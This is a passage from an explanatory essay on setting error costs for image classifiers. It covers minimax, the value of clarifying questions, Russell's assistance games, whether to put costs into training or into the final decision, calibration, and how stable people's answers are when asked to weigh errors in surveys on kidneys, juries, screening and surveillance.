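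Minimax also depends on the unit of cost. Suppose one expert says the insult costs 100 and the harmless mistake 1, and another says both cost 1. For our photo, the worst-case cost is 10 for "gorilla" and 0.9 for "person", so the rule picks "person". If the second expert instead writes 200 for both errors, which is the same ratio, the worst-case costs become 20 and 180, and the rule picks "gorilla". Wang and Tang warn about this problem when they object to earlier work that rescaled every matrix so that one error always cost 1. To use minimax, a designer has to get all the experts to use the same unit, which is much harder than getting their ratios.

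In Guan and colleagues' method, the designer sets no costs, only the largest share of each group that the classifier may refuse. The method then looks for the two cut-offs that best separate the groups within those limits. One test used data on 1,000 German bank customers, of whom 300 were bad risks and 700 were good ones. When the classifier could refuse up to 10% of each group, it caught 72% of the bad risks that it labeled. When it could refuse up to 30% of the good risks, it caught 99%, but it separated the groups slightly less well overall than with the stricter limit. A bank manager may well find such limits easier to set than costs, but choosing 10% for one group and 30% for the other is still a judgment about which errors matter more, and the manager may make it without noticing.

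### Which question next, and when to stop

A system with many possible questions can calculate the value of each one, subtract the burden of asking it, and ask the one with the highest net value. It stops when no question has a positive net value. In the photo example, "gorilla" and a refusal have the same expected loss when r is 5. Even if r could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000, the only question needed for this photo is whether one insult is worse than five harmless mistakes.

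If the system has narrowed r to either 2 or 1,000, Russell's simpler question is worthless by this measure, because the answer is the same for both values. The question about five harmless mistakes would lower the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.35.

Calculating the value of one question at a time can make the system stop asking too early. Suppose again that r is either 1 or 1,000, and that several people can answer independently, each with a 90% chance of being right. If one person says that r is 1, there is still a 10% chance that it is 1,000, so the average is about 101 and the system still refuses. One answer can't change the decision, so its value is exactly zero. If three people all say that r is 1, the average falls to about 2.4 and the system prints "gorilla", with an expected loss of about 0.24. A system that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first person, even though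 asking all three lowers the expected loss by about 0.1 per photo.

Minimax regret provides a stopping rule that doesn't need probabilities for the possible values of r. Regret is how much greater a decision's loss is than the best decision's, given the true r. For r between 1 and 1,000, refusing our photo has a regret of at most 0.4, which occurs when r is 1. The highest regret is 0.8 for "person" and 99.5 for "gorilla". The system therefore refuses, and it asks questions to lower the 0.4 until the highest regret is below a limit the designer has set. For this photo, asking whether r is above 5 lowers it to zero. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) cites 2006 work by Boutilier and colleagues that chooses questions in this way and stops once it can identify a nearly optimal decision.

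Calvo Pascual and Mazurek consider someone who wants to find the best of several alternatives and can say how many times better one is than another. Fifteen alternatives make 105 pairs, and most of those pairs are between alternatives that have no chance of winning. Their method starts with a few comparisons that link all the alternatives. It re-ranks them after each answer, then compares the current leader with the highest-ranked alternative it hasn't been compared with. They argue that comparing two alternatives directly reduces uncertainty about the difference between them more than any other single question does.

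In simulations with 15 alternatives, asking 45 questions worked almost as well as asking all 105. With 45 questions, the method found the best alternative in 85.9%, 75.2% and 65.2% of runs as the answers became noisier. With all 105, it did so in 85.5%, 76.1% and 67.5%.

The method stops when it calculates that the leading alternative has at most a 10% chance of being more than 5% worse than the best one, or when it reaches a fixed maximum number of questions. With 11 or 15 alternatives, this rule saved 11–36% of the questions allowed after the initial ones. Between 28% and 70% of runs met the 10% condition, depending on the setting, and the others reached the maximum. Among runs that met the condition, the leading alternative was more than 5% worse than the best in at most 9.5% of cases. When the method started by assuming more consistent answers, that figure rose to over 17% for the noisiest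 answers, which shows that a stopping rule can be overconfident for the same reason as a classifier.

The respondents were all simulated, and Calvo Pascual and Mazurek call an experiment with people the main next step. Finding a winner, such as the worst of 15 suspicious errors, is also easier than learning how many times worse one error is than another, which a classifier needs. The tolerance is easier to apply to classifiers, because a system that can already choose labels with a loss at most 5% above the minimum has little reason to ask more questions.

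### Disasters with almost no probability

The value of a question depends on the probabilities the system assigns before asking, so it can be tiny for the errors the designer would most want to hear about. Suppose the system assigns a probability of one in a million to r = 1,000 and the rest to r = 1. It labels our photo "gorilla", and asking would reduce the expected loss by only about 0.0001 per photo. If asking itself adds 60 to the loss, the question is worthwhile only if the answer applies to more than about 600,000 such photos. A system that handles billions of photos might still ask, but only after many more valuable questions. If the system assigns zero probability to high ratios, the question has no value, however many photos there are.

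Minimax regret helps with this problem, because a ratio of 1,000 counts fully as long as it is on the list. It doesn't help when the system gives the error almost no probability. In the case of Flickr's "jungle gym" label, suppose the system gives a photo a one in ten million chance of showing a concentration camp. Even if that error is 100,000 times as bad as a harmless mistake, its expected loss is only 0.01 harmless mistakes. The system prints "jungle gym" with or without the designer's answer, so by its own estimate the question is worth nothing. If the true chance for such photos is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is 10 and the system should have refused to label the photo, but its overconfidence led it to print the label and left it no reason to ask.

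A designer could reserve some questions for errors that would be terrible, regardless of the questions' calculated value, but that value can't help to find those errors.

### Assistance games

Russell treats this behavior as part of a more general problem that he calls an assistance game (originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). The simplest version has one human and one robot. The robot's task is to maximize a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is, but only the human knows the function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities from what the human does and says.

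In the photo application, the designer is the human and the unknown reward function is the cost matrix with its signs reversed. Printing a label, refusing and asking are all moves in the game, so the system needs no special instruction to ask or refuse. It asks or refuses when doing so has the best expected result.

In the McKinsey interview *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, Russell gives the example of a machine that knows its user wants a coffee but not how much the user minds the price. The user is in an expensive hotel in Paris, where a coffee costs €13. Russell thinks the machine should ask whether the user still wants it or would rather wait ten minutes for a cheaper one from around the corner. Asking is worthwhile because the answer determines which coffee the machine buys, and a short delay does little harm. If the coffee cost €3, the machine should probably buy it without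 asking.

An assistance game differs from a plain series of questions because the human knows that the robot is learning. Russell notes that the human may try to teach the robot, and that the robot can allow for this when interpreting the human's actions. For example, a designer who wants a system to stop insulting people might say, to be safe, that an insult is a million times worse than a harmless mistake. A system that takes this answer literally will refuse far too often. If the system recognizes the designer's intention, it can correct for it, provided its model of the designer is right.

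According to Russell's 2022 essay, a robot that is uncertain about the human's preferences never has a reason to prevent the human from switching it off. The calculation resembles the one for the value of a question. Suppose an action is equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 or a harm of 20. Acting is worth −5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the human knows which it is and switches the robot off only in the harmful case, leaving the choice to the human is worth 5 on average. A robot that is sure whether the action is harmful gains nothing from leaving the choice to the human, just as a system that is sure of r gains nothing by asking.

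Another result comes closer to describing a machine that refuses with no prospect of an answer. Russell writes that the robot will generally avoid changing features of the world whose value it doesn't know, citing a paper by Shah and colleagues on preferences "implicit in the state of the world". People have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a vase that is still standing is some evidence that somebody wants it there. This is a good reason for a household robot to leave things alone, but a much weaker reason for a photo application to leave a new photo unlabeled, since the photo lacks a label only because nobody has labeled it yet.

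Russell also reports that a robot that solves an assistance game can't leave the human worse off on average, but only under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its initial probabilities. The support is the set of reward functions to which the robot gives a probability above zero. If none of them includes the true loss from an insult, no answer from the designer can raise that loss's probability above zero, and the system may print the label because it has no reason to ask.

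## Whether the costs belong in training or in the final decision

Engineers can use a designer's answers about costs in training or in the final decision. They can weight the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so that mistakes on costly cases change the program more. Or they can train with a standard loss and apply the costs only when the program turns its posterior probabilities into a label. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) describes a long dispute over which is better. Both lead to the same decisions when data is unlimited and the program is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. Real programs have limited data and limited flexibility, so the choice can matter.

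### What cross-entropy measures

The usual training loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. For one training photo, it is −log p, where p is the probability the program gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The goal of training is to lower the average loss over all the training photos.

Suppose that 90% of the photos of a certain kind show gorillas and 10% show people. If the program reports a probability p of "gorilla" for all of them, its average loss is

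−0.9 × log p − 0.1 × log(1 − p)

When the true frequency is 0.9, the expected log loss for a predicted probability p is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 0.47 at p = 0.99. Its slope is (p − 0.9) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative below 0.9 and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at the true frequency. *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026) gives this proof for any true probability, and a similar one for squared error. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper.

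Minimizing cross-entropy is meant to produce accurate probabilities. It doesn't require treating all errors as equally bad, because it doesn't determine which label to print. A designer who thinks the insult is a hundred times as bad as the harmless mistake needs the same probability, 0.9, as one who thinks they are equally bad.

On a single photo, cross-entropy treats all wrong labels alike. Ho and Wookey (2020) point out in *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function* that the loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. If a photo shows a person and the program gives "person" 0.6, the loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to "gorilla" or to "bus". But if some similar-looking photos show gorillas and none show buses, a program that puts the 0.4 on "bus" will have a very high loss on the gorilla photos. The average loss over all these photos is lowest when every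 label has its true probability.

### What is left of Russell's diagnosis

Google probably trained its program with cross-entropy, though this is unconfirmed. If it did, Russell's premise of uniform loss doesn't accurately describe the training. The app would have treated all errors as equally bad only afterwards, when choosing a label, if it simply printed the most probable one. In that case, Google could have kept the trained program and changed only the rule that picks the label.

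Most of his argument still holds after this correction. Someone still has to supply the costs for choosing a label from the probabilities, because cross-entropy doesn't provide them. The correction also fits his distinction between perceiving and acting, since a program trained with cross-entropy is close to the purely perceptual program he describes.

However, this defense of cross-entropy assumes that training finds the right probabilities. Komisarenko notes that training rarely reaches the best possible loss, because data are finite, programs are imperfect and the search for good settings is hard. When a program can't get every probability right, the training loss affects which ones it gets wrong. Unweighted cross-entropy gives a photo of a person the same weight as a photo of a terrier. A designer might reasonably expect that giving photos of people more weight would make the program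 more accurate on them, where accuracy matters most.

### A test with X-rays and photos

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested the expectation that training a program on a person's own objective gives better results by that objective. They call this the aligned learning premise. In their main example, pneumonia, if missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it seems natural to make the training loss on pneumonia cases 99 times as large.

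They compared two procedures. In weighted training, they multiplied the cross-entropy on every image of one chosen condition by 99 relative to the rest. In the other procedure, they trained the same network without weights, then multiplied its probability for each label by that label's weight and rescaled the results to sum to 1. With two labels, a 2% probability of pneumonia becomes 0.02 × 99 = 1.98, the other label stays at 0.98, and rescaling gives pneumonia a probability of about 67%. They then scored both procedures on new images by the weighted loss, which weighted training is designed to minimize.

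The first application used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with one disease or with no finding. The second used CIFAR, a standard collection of small photos sorted into 10 or 100 categories, and put the extra weight on the hardest category. Autor and colleagues trained every network five times to separate real differences from chance. The averages were:

| Label with a weight of 99 | Weighted loss after weighted training | Weighted loss after later adjustment | Reduction |
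|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (10 categories) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree (100 categories) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Adjusting the decision after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in every row. For pneumonia, it was better in all five runs and at each of the 40 passes through the training data. Using neither weights nor the adjustment did worse than weighted training, so the costs had to be included at one stage or the other.

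The labels improved less than the probabilities. Autor and colleagues also scored the final labels, counting a correct label on the chosen condition 99 times as much as any other. By this measure, later adjustment was better by 5.8% for pneumonia, 2.3% for pneumothorax, 0.9% for maple trees and 0.1% for cats. It made no difference for cardiomegaly or infiltration. A classifier that outputs only labels would often have behaved almost the same under either procedure.

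Autor and colleagues published these results as a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. For each run, they reported results from the stage of training that scored best on the test images. This inflates both procedures' scores, though probably about equally. More important for Russell's example, the weights depended only on the true label. Missing pneumonia had the same cost whichever wrong label the network chose, so the experiments didn't test a cost matrix in which calling a person "gorilla" is far worse than calling a person "bus".

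Earlier work had suggested that the choice makes little difference. Autor and colleagues cite Elkan, who conjectured this in 2001, and Vanderschueren and colleagues, who compared the approaches in 2022 and concluded that using the costs in the decision strategy matters more than the stage at which they enter.

### Why weighting might make a program learn less

Three of the same economists, Caplin, Martin and Marx, had studied the pneumonia problem earlier in *Modeling Machine Learning* (2022). They trained networks to answer only whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, with cost ratios of about 2.3, 9 and 99. They then converted each network's outputs to suit each of the three weighted losses and scored the network by that loss.

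The network trained with a ratio of 2.3 had the lowest loss at all three ratios, including 99. If training simply found the best program from a fixed set, the network trained with a ratio of 99 should have had the lowest loss at that ratio. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, with the better network's loss less than 0.4% lower at a ratio of 99.

Caplin and colleagues explain this by treating learning as if it carried its own penalty, which they call a pseudo-cost. On this model, training stops improving a program when greater accuracy would lower the loss too little to outweigh the pseudo-cost. They suggest that something like this may happen because engineers often use the training loss to decide when to slow or stop training. Their results fitted the model, but when they resampled the data, the fit held in only 53% of the samples.

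The later study also gives a reason why weighting reduces the benefit of learning. With a weight ratio of 99, the weighted loss is lowest when the network outputs about 92% for patients with a 10% probability of pneumonia and 99% for patients with a 50% probability. These outputs are so close that telling the two groups apart hardly lowers the weighted loss. If the groups are equally large and the two weights add up to the same total in both losses, separating the groups lowers the unweighted loss about 13 times as much as the weighted one.

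This doesn't fully explain the result. A doctor with a cost ratio of 99 should act on any probability above 1%, so the decision is the same for a patient at 10% and a patient at 50%, and separating them should have little effect on the weighted loss. Close to the 1% threshold, however, separating patients can lower the weighted loss more than the unweighted one. The reduction is about 15% larger when separating patients at 0.1% from patients at 1.9%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Only about 0.3% of their training X-rays showed pneumonia, so a large share of the patients must have been in that range.

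Two other effects may have contributed. First, a network that learns to separate 10% from 50% may pick up visual features that also help it near 1%, although neither study tested this. Second, when there are many labels, a large weight on one leaves relatively little for the others, so training does less to teach the network to tell those apart. This would explain why weighting did so much more harm with many labels than in the earlier study with two.

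### When weighting should help

Ho and Wookey argue for putting the costs into training. For two labels, their loss is cross-entropy weighted by the estimated real cost of each error. For more than two labels, they add a penalty for specific pairs of true and predicted labels. When a photo shows a person, the loss can include −w × log(1 − p), where p is the program's probability for "gorilla" and w is the extra cost of that error. This loss can represent Russell's example. Ho and Wookey mention Google's removal of the gorilla label as an extreme way of dealing with such errors.

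They tested the two-label version on handwritten digits, with 630 images of one digit hidden among 63,000 images of the others. Missing the rare digit cost $2,000 and a false alarm cost $100. Over 100 trials, the average cost per image was $2.81 with their loss, $5.78 with ordinary cross-entropy and a threshold of 0.5, and $4.11 when they chose the threshold that maximized F1, a common score that balances misses against false alarms without considering their costs.

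Neither comparison method used the costs. When the two errors cost $2,000 and $100, the right threshold is 100/2,100, or about 4.8%, but Ho and Wookey didn't try it. The experiment therefore shows only the undisputed point that using the costs is better than ignoring them.

In the second experiment, one particular confusion between two digits cost 20 times as much as any other. The new loss reduced the average number of these confusions from 6.67 to 2.57 and the total cost by about 9%, while overall errors rose slightly, from 3.56% to 3.62%. This is closer to what a photo application needs. But the comparison network again had no costs in its decision rule, so we can't tell whether the improvement required a different way of training.

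Finocchiaro and colleagues make a stronger case, because they compare weighted training with the best possible threshold. They consider a program that is too simple to represent the true probabilities but can draw the right boundary between two labels. In their example, each input has two numerical features, x₁ and x₂, and the probability of the first label depends on the ratio x₁/x₂. For any cost ratio, the correct boundary is a straight line through the origin whose slope depends on the costs. If the threshold for printing the first label is 0.9, the line is x₁ = 1.1 × x₂.

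The program can only compute a weighted sum of the two features. Training it with ordinary cross-entropy gives x₂ a weight of zero, because the examples are symmetrical, so its boundary is a vertical line. Changing the threshold moves this line left or right but can't tilt it, so some decisions will be wrong whatever threshold the designer picks. Training with a loss that includes the costs can tilt the line.

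Finocchiaro and colleagues' proof that weighting succeeds applies to a family of losses built directly from the cost matrix, such as a weighted hinge loss, which trains a program to make the decision without producing probabilities. Weighted cross-entropy needs stronger assumptions. They also found that cost-sensitive training did better on public datasets, mainly with very simple programs, though the assumptions behind the theory are hard to check in practice. They don't recommend such losses in general, because a program trained for one cost matrix is less useful to people with other costs.

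These results are compatible with the X-ray study, which used a 121-layer network. Weighting is most likely to help a small program whose error costs are settled. A designer who is unsure which case applies can train both ways and compare the actual cost of the decisions on new examples, as long as the unweighted program's threshold is based on those costs.

### Familiar losses as averages over possible costs

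Some standard losses can also be derived from assumptions about costs, so the distinction between standard and cost-based losses is less sharp than the dispute suggests. In *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) consider a designer who doesn't know the exact costs but can say how likely different values are. They average the cost of the resulting decisions over these values and use the average as a training loss. For distributions in the Beta family, these losses include squared error, cross-entropy and uniform loss.

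A short calculation shows how. Let calling a person a gorilla cost c and calling a gorilla a person cost 1 − c, so the cost ratio r is c/(1 − c). The system prints "gorilla" when the probability p that it gives to that label is at least c. If the photo does show a gorilla, there is an error only when c is above p, and it costs 1 − c. When all values of c between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average cost is

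∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)² / 2

which is half the squared error. If each value of c instead has a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), the factor 1 − c cancels and the result is

∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −log p

which is cross-entropy. (These weights have an infinite total, so cross-entropy is a limiting case and not an average over a true probability distribution.) If all the weight is on c = 0.5, the cost is 0.5 when p is below 0.5 and zero otherwise, which is uniform loss apart from the scale.

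Cross-entropy gives equal weight to every tenfold range of the cost ratio, so ratios from 1 to 10 count as much as ratios from 1,000 to 10,000. A loss that assumes equal costs puts all its weight on a ratio of 1. In this limited sense, a program trained with cross-entropy already allows for uncertainty about costs, as Russell recommends. The program still needs an actual ratio, or an average of the possible ones, when it picks a label.

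Komisarenko and Kull also trained networks with losses from across the Beta family. Komisarenko's thesis reports that the most successful loss was one that treats nearly equal costs as most likely. Out of 63 candidate losses, it was among the ten best on 53% of 99 cost measures, most of which assumed other distributions of costs. As in the X-ray study, the best training loss was often not the one that matched the costs. But this Beta loss beat cross-entropy in most comparisons, so cross-entropy isn't necessarily the best standard loss to start from. On one set of chest X-rays with very unequal costs, the Beta loss did 3% worse than the best of the common losses. Komisarenko adds that people are often least certain about the costs of rare and expensive errors, and that the method takes the designer's distribution of costs as given.

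### Revising the costs after each answer

A system that asks questions has a practical reason to keep the costs out of training. If it uses them only in the decision, it can recompute the expected costs after every answer and change its labels immediately. With weighted training, an engineer would have to retrain the network whenever an answer changed the weights. The search for one cost ratio by comparing confusion matrices took up to 20 questions, which could mean 20 rounds of training. Choosing the questions would be even harder, because the system must work out what it would do after each possible answer to calculate a question's value. Keeping the costs out of training also lets designers who disagree about them use the same set of probabilities.

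Engineers can sometimes undo the weighting. Autor and colleagues show that dividing each output by its weight and rescaling recovers the probabilities, if the network's outputs minimize the weighted loss. With a ratio of 99, an output of 99% for pneumonia becomes 50%. An engineer who forgets this step and applies the costs again in the decision counts them twice. The system then behaves as if the ratio were 99 × 99 = 9,801 and flags patients whose probability of pneumonia is as low as about 0.01%.

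With either procedure, the decision rule needs well-calibrated probabilities, which training with cross-entropy encourages but doesn't guarantee. Caplin and colleagues found that their unweighted network was close to calibrated, but they had averaged several networks and stopped training early, both of which tend to improve calibration. Komisarenko cites a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues, who found that modern deep networks trained with cross-entropy tend to be overconfident.

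The standard fix is temperature scaling. An engineer divides the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities, and chooses the temperature that works best on examples the network hasn't trained on. With two labels and a temperature of 2, a reported probability of 0.9999 becomes about 0.99. The most probable label stays the same, but with a cost ratio of 1,000 the system now prints "person" instead of "gorilla".

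Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every photo. If a network is overconfident only on photos of people with dark skin, and few of the examples used to choose the temperature are photos of them, the best overall temperature will be close to 1 and will leave the probabilities for those photos almost unchanged. To find this problem, the designer needs enough test photos of dark-skinned people to check the network's calibration on them separately.

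## How far the answers can be trusted and whose they should be

Every method for learning a cost ratio assumes that the designer has a fixed ratio in mind and can reveal it by answering questions. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly outside image labeling. They have asked people to choose between kidney patients, or to weigh errors such as wrongful convictions, missed cancers and false alarms at airports.

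### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in up to five ways, such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order to make them harder to recognize. The analysis covers the 52 participants who gave at least 300 answers.

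On three of the repeated pairs, almost everyone favored the same patient, and participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the other three, where participants disagreed, they gave their usual answer only 86–88% of the time. Five of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

Careless clicking explains little of this inconsistency. Participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They weren't rushing either, since their unusual answers to the disputed pairs took longer on average than their usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. Answers changed most often when the two patients scored almost equally under that person's weights.

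A designer who says today that misclassifying a person as an animal is worse than mistaking a dog for a cat, as in Russell's sample question, will almost certainly say so next week. But to find a cost ratio, the system has to look for the point where two options seem equally bad to the designer, so its most informative questions are close calls, which people answer least consistently.

Leaving out the close calls would make the answers look more reliable, but the system would learn less. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called one response only slightly better, they did so in 17 out of 29, not much above chance. The researchers then tested their models only on the pairs where people had called one response much better.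 A system that kept only the clear answers about costs might learn that the cost ratio r is between 1 and 1,000, but have no answers to narrow that range.

Inconsistent answers have a limited effect on the labels. Suppose a designer's answers imply that the ratio r is 5 on some days and 20 on others. The system prints "gorilla" when the probability of that label is at least 0.83 if r is 5, or at least 0.95 if r is 20. Only photos with probabilities between those two thresholds get a different label depending on the day.

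### Noise or a change of mind

A person who answers differently the second time may have been tired, or may have thought more and reached a better view. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study with more people to find out which. They analyzed 404 participants who had completed at least three sessions. On average, these participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, depending on how difficult the trade-off was.

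Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models. About a third of the participants were relatively stable in both their answers and their models, and they tended to rely more and more on the feature they cared about most. Another third or so were unstable in both and kept shifting weight from one feature to another. The researchers also trained a network on each person's answers, and the error rate on new answers was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group.

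Some of the apparent change comes from the modeling. Boerstler and colleagues found that models trained on two different sessions with the same person agreed about 80% of the time. Even for a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule, the models agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine a model exactly. Still, 80% is low, given that models of two different people agreed 73% of the time.

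Researchers can't tell from the choices alone why someone began to choose differently. Participants who came to rely on one feature may have been saving effort, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. But they may instead have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the system should use their later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

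In one image-rating study, a rater's answers seem to have changed because the rater learned. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a community member scored some of the same images again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After examining the disagreements, the researchers concluded that the rater had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people, and that the images weren't ambiguous. This is only one person, but a designer at Google could easily have changed in the same way after reading Alciné's complaint. Averaging that designer's answers from before and after would dilute the better-informed ones.

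A change of mind can be especially harmful when the system chooses the questions, because it uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulated people who changed their preferences partway through a series of up to 50 comparisons. One method kept a probability for each possible set of preferences and chose the question expected to be most informative. When the options had five features, this method soon outperformed random questions again, in some cases within 10 answers of the change. When they had ten features and the change came late, it often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the series.

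The method also lost much of its advantage when the simulated people cared about several features it didn't account for. It handled random mistakes in single answers well. So a system that chooses its questions strategically seems safe to use when a designer makes occasional mistakes, but less safe when the designer is still working out what they think.

### How the wording changes the answer

Criminal trials are a convenient test because people weigh only two errors. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this means a wrongful conviction is at least ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

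Since 1985, the General Social Survey has periodically asked Americans whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to let a guilty person go free. Over the years, 74% have said convicting the innocent is worse, and 26% letting the guilty go free. Many respondents refused to choose, so Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, suspected that the question missed some people's views. They asked which error does more harm to society and added a third option, "The errors are equally bad". Of more than 12,000 people, 61% chose the new option, 25% said wrongful convictions were worse, and 14% said wrongful acquittals were worse.

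A system that used the first question would estimate a cost ratio above 1 for most Americans, while one that used the second would estimate a ratio of exactly 1 for most. The third option may also attract people who have a slight preference but would rather not state it. If the two surveys reached similar people, about four out of five of those who called the errors equal would have picked wrongful conviction when forced to choose. Garrett and Mitchell tried other versions of the question, including one with "somewhat" and "much" more harmful as options, and report the same overall pattern.

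People's answers about which errors are worse are related to the decisions they make. In one of Garrett's experiments, mock jurors saw the same evidence, and 58% of those more concerned about wrongful acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those more concerned about wrongful convictions.

Ratings give yet another result. Garrett and Mitchell had earlier asked 689 people to rate the seriousness of each error from one to six. The averages were 5.78 for wrongful convictions and 5.10 for wrongful acquittals. The ratio of these averages, 1.13, isn't a cost ratio because the scale stops at six. Someone who considers both errors extremely serious, but one a hundred times worse than the other, can't express that difference on it.

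Even a proper trade-off question can mislead if people can only agree or disagree. In a Texas trial, a lawyer asked 61 prospective jurors whether they accepted Blackstone's statement, and 49 disagreed. The appeal court pointed out that the 49 might have thought ten was too many or too few, or that no error was acceptable. A system that assigned all 49 a ratio below 10 could be badly wrong about some of them.

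### How many innocent passengers

European Union law lets authorities use computers to screen air passengers' records for terrorists and other serious criminals. Such people are so rare that even a 99.9% accurate system would be expected to wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025) studied how many false alarms the Finnish public would accept.

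They decided against the usual method, in which people rate scenarios on a five-point scale, mainly because rating false alarms by themselves doesn't make people weigh privacy against security. Five points are also too few to distinguish one number of false alarms from the next. And each rating covers only one number, although someone who accepts 10 false alarms presumably accepts 9 as well.

Instead, each of 1,550 adults read a scenario with 200 passengers. A computer had flagged some of them, and officers had then found that between 1 and 30 were innocent and up to four were real threats. Respondents chose between a statement that put identifying criminals first, even if this meant more false alarms, and one that put innocent passengers' privacy first, even if this meant fewer warnings about criminals. If someone saw 10 false alarms and chose security, the researchers took the number of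 false alarms they would accept to be between 10 and 200. If the person chose privacy, the researchers took it to be below 10. They then used a statistical model to estimate the typical acceptable number from these ranges.

The estimate was 25.8 false alarms per 200 passengers (about 13%) for air travel and 22.1 (about 11%) for sea travel, although an innocent passenger faced the same consequences in both cases.

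Nobody saw a scenario with more than 30 false alarms, so people who would accept 31 gave the same answer as people who would accept 150. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the curve the researchers assumed above 30. More seriously, Wernick and colleagues found no sign that the number of criminals in the scenario affected the answers. Someone weighing false alarms against missed criminals should care whether the system had caught four or none. The survey may have measured a general attitude to security more than a cost ratio.

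Wernick and colleagues add that respondents may have regarded wrongful flagging as something that happens to other people.

### False alarms in cancer screening

Most people who go for cancer screening could suffer either error, a missed cancer or a false alarm. Even so, researchers have obtained very different numbers:

| Respondents | Benefit | False alarms accepted in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Women asked about breast screening in a choice experiment | One death avoided | 48 on average |
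| Participants in a study of ovarian screening | One life saved | 205 on average |
| US survey on breast screening | One life saved | 500 or more for 63% of people, 10,000 or more for 37% |
| Health professionals asked about bowel scans | One more cancer found | About 1,250 |
| Patients asked about bowel scans | One more cancer found | About 4,250 |

The first two figures come from *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*. The US survey, from 2000, had 479 respondents, and *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review, notes concerns about bias in the survey's sample. The two groups asked about breast screening judged almost the same trade-off, but more than a third of one group accepted a figure at least 200 times the other group's average. Respondents to the US survey said directly what was acceptable, whereas researchers in the choice experiment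 inferred it from people's choices between screening programs.

The bowel scan figures come from *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*. Participants chose between a standard scan and an enhanced one that was 10% better at detecting disease but wrongly flagged more healthy people. The median participant accepted the enhanced scan until it flagged an extra 45% of healthy people when the disease was cancer, and an extra 15% when it was polyps.

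The researchers converted these percentages into 2,250 false alarms for each extra cancer diagnosed and 6 for each extra polyp. The first number is 375 times the second, but the participants' limits differed only by a factor of three. The remaining factor of 125 comes from the researchers' assumption that 0.2% of people screened had cancer and 25% had polyps. Both ratios may reflect the participants' values if they took these rates into account, but if they mainly compared percentages, most of the difference between the ratios comes from the researchers' arithmetic.

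### Errors described and errors lived through

A false alarm described in a few words on a survey may take years to live through. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* reports that six months after a false alarm for breast cancer, doctors had declared only 64% of the women free of the disease, and that clearing them all took two years.

*Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* contains evidence from both sides of this gap. In a European survey of 1,018 women, over 60% would accept a 20% chance of a false alarm for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. Two other European studies followed 671 women who had actually had false alarms. Three years later, these women still reported more psychological and social harm than women with normal results. A US study found only anxiety, which was gone within a year.

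The women in the survey and the women with false alarms were different people, so these studies don't show that experience would have changed anyone's ratio. A woman who has had a false alarm might still think the screening was worth it. Asking the same women before and after would show whether a false alarm changes the ratio. For now, it seems reasonable to worry that a designer who reads "person labeled as gorilla" in a list of possible errors will judge it less serious than Alciné did when he saw his own photos.

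### People who refuse to trade

In the bowel scan study, 25% of participants wouldn't trade at all when the disease was cancer, and 16% wouldn't when it was polyps. A person who refuses may have a ratio above the highest one offered, may reject the idea that many small harms can add up to a grave one, or may have looked only at the cancers.

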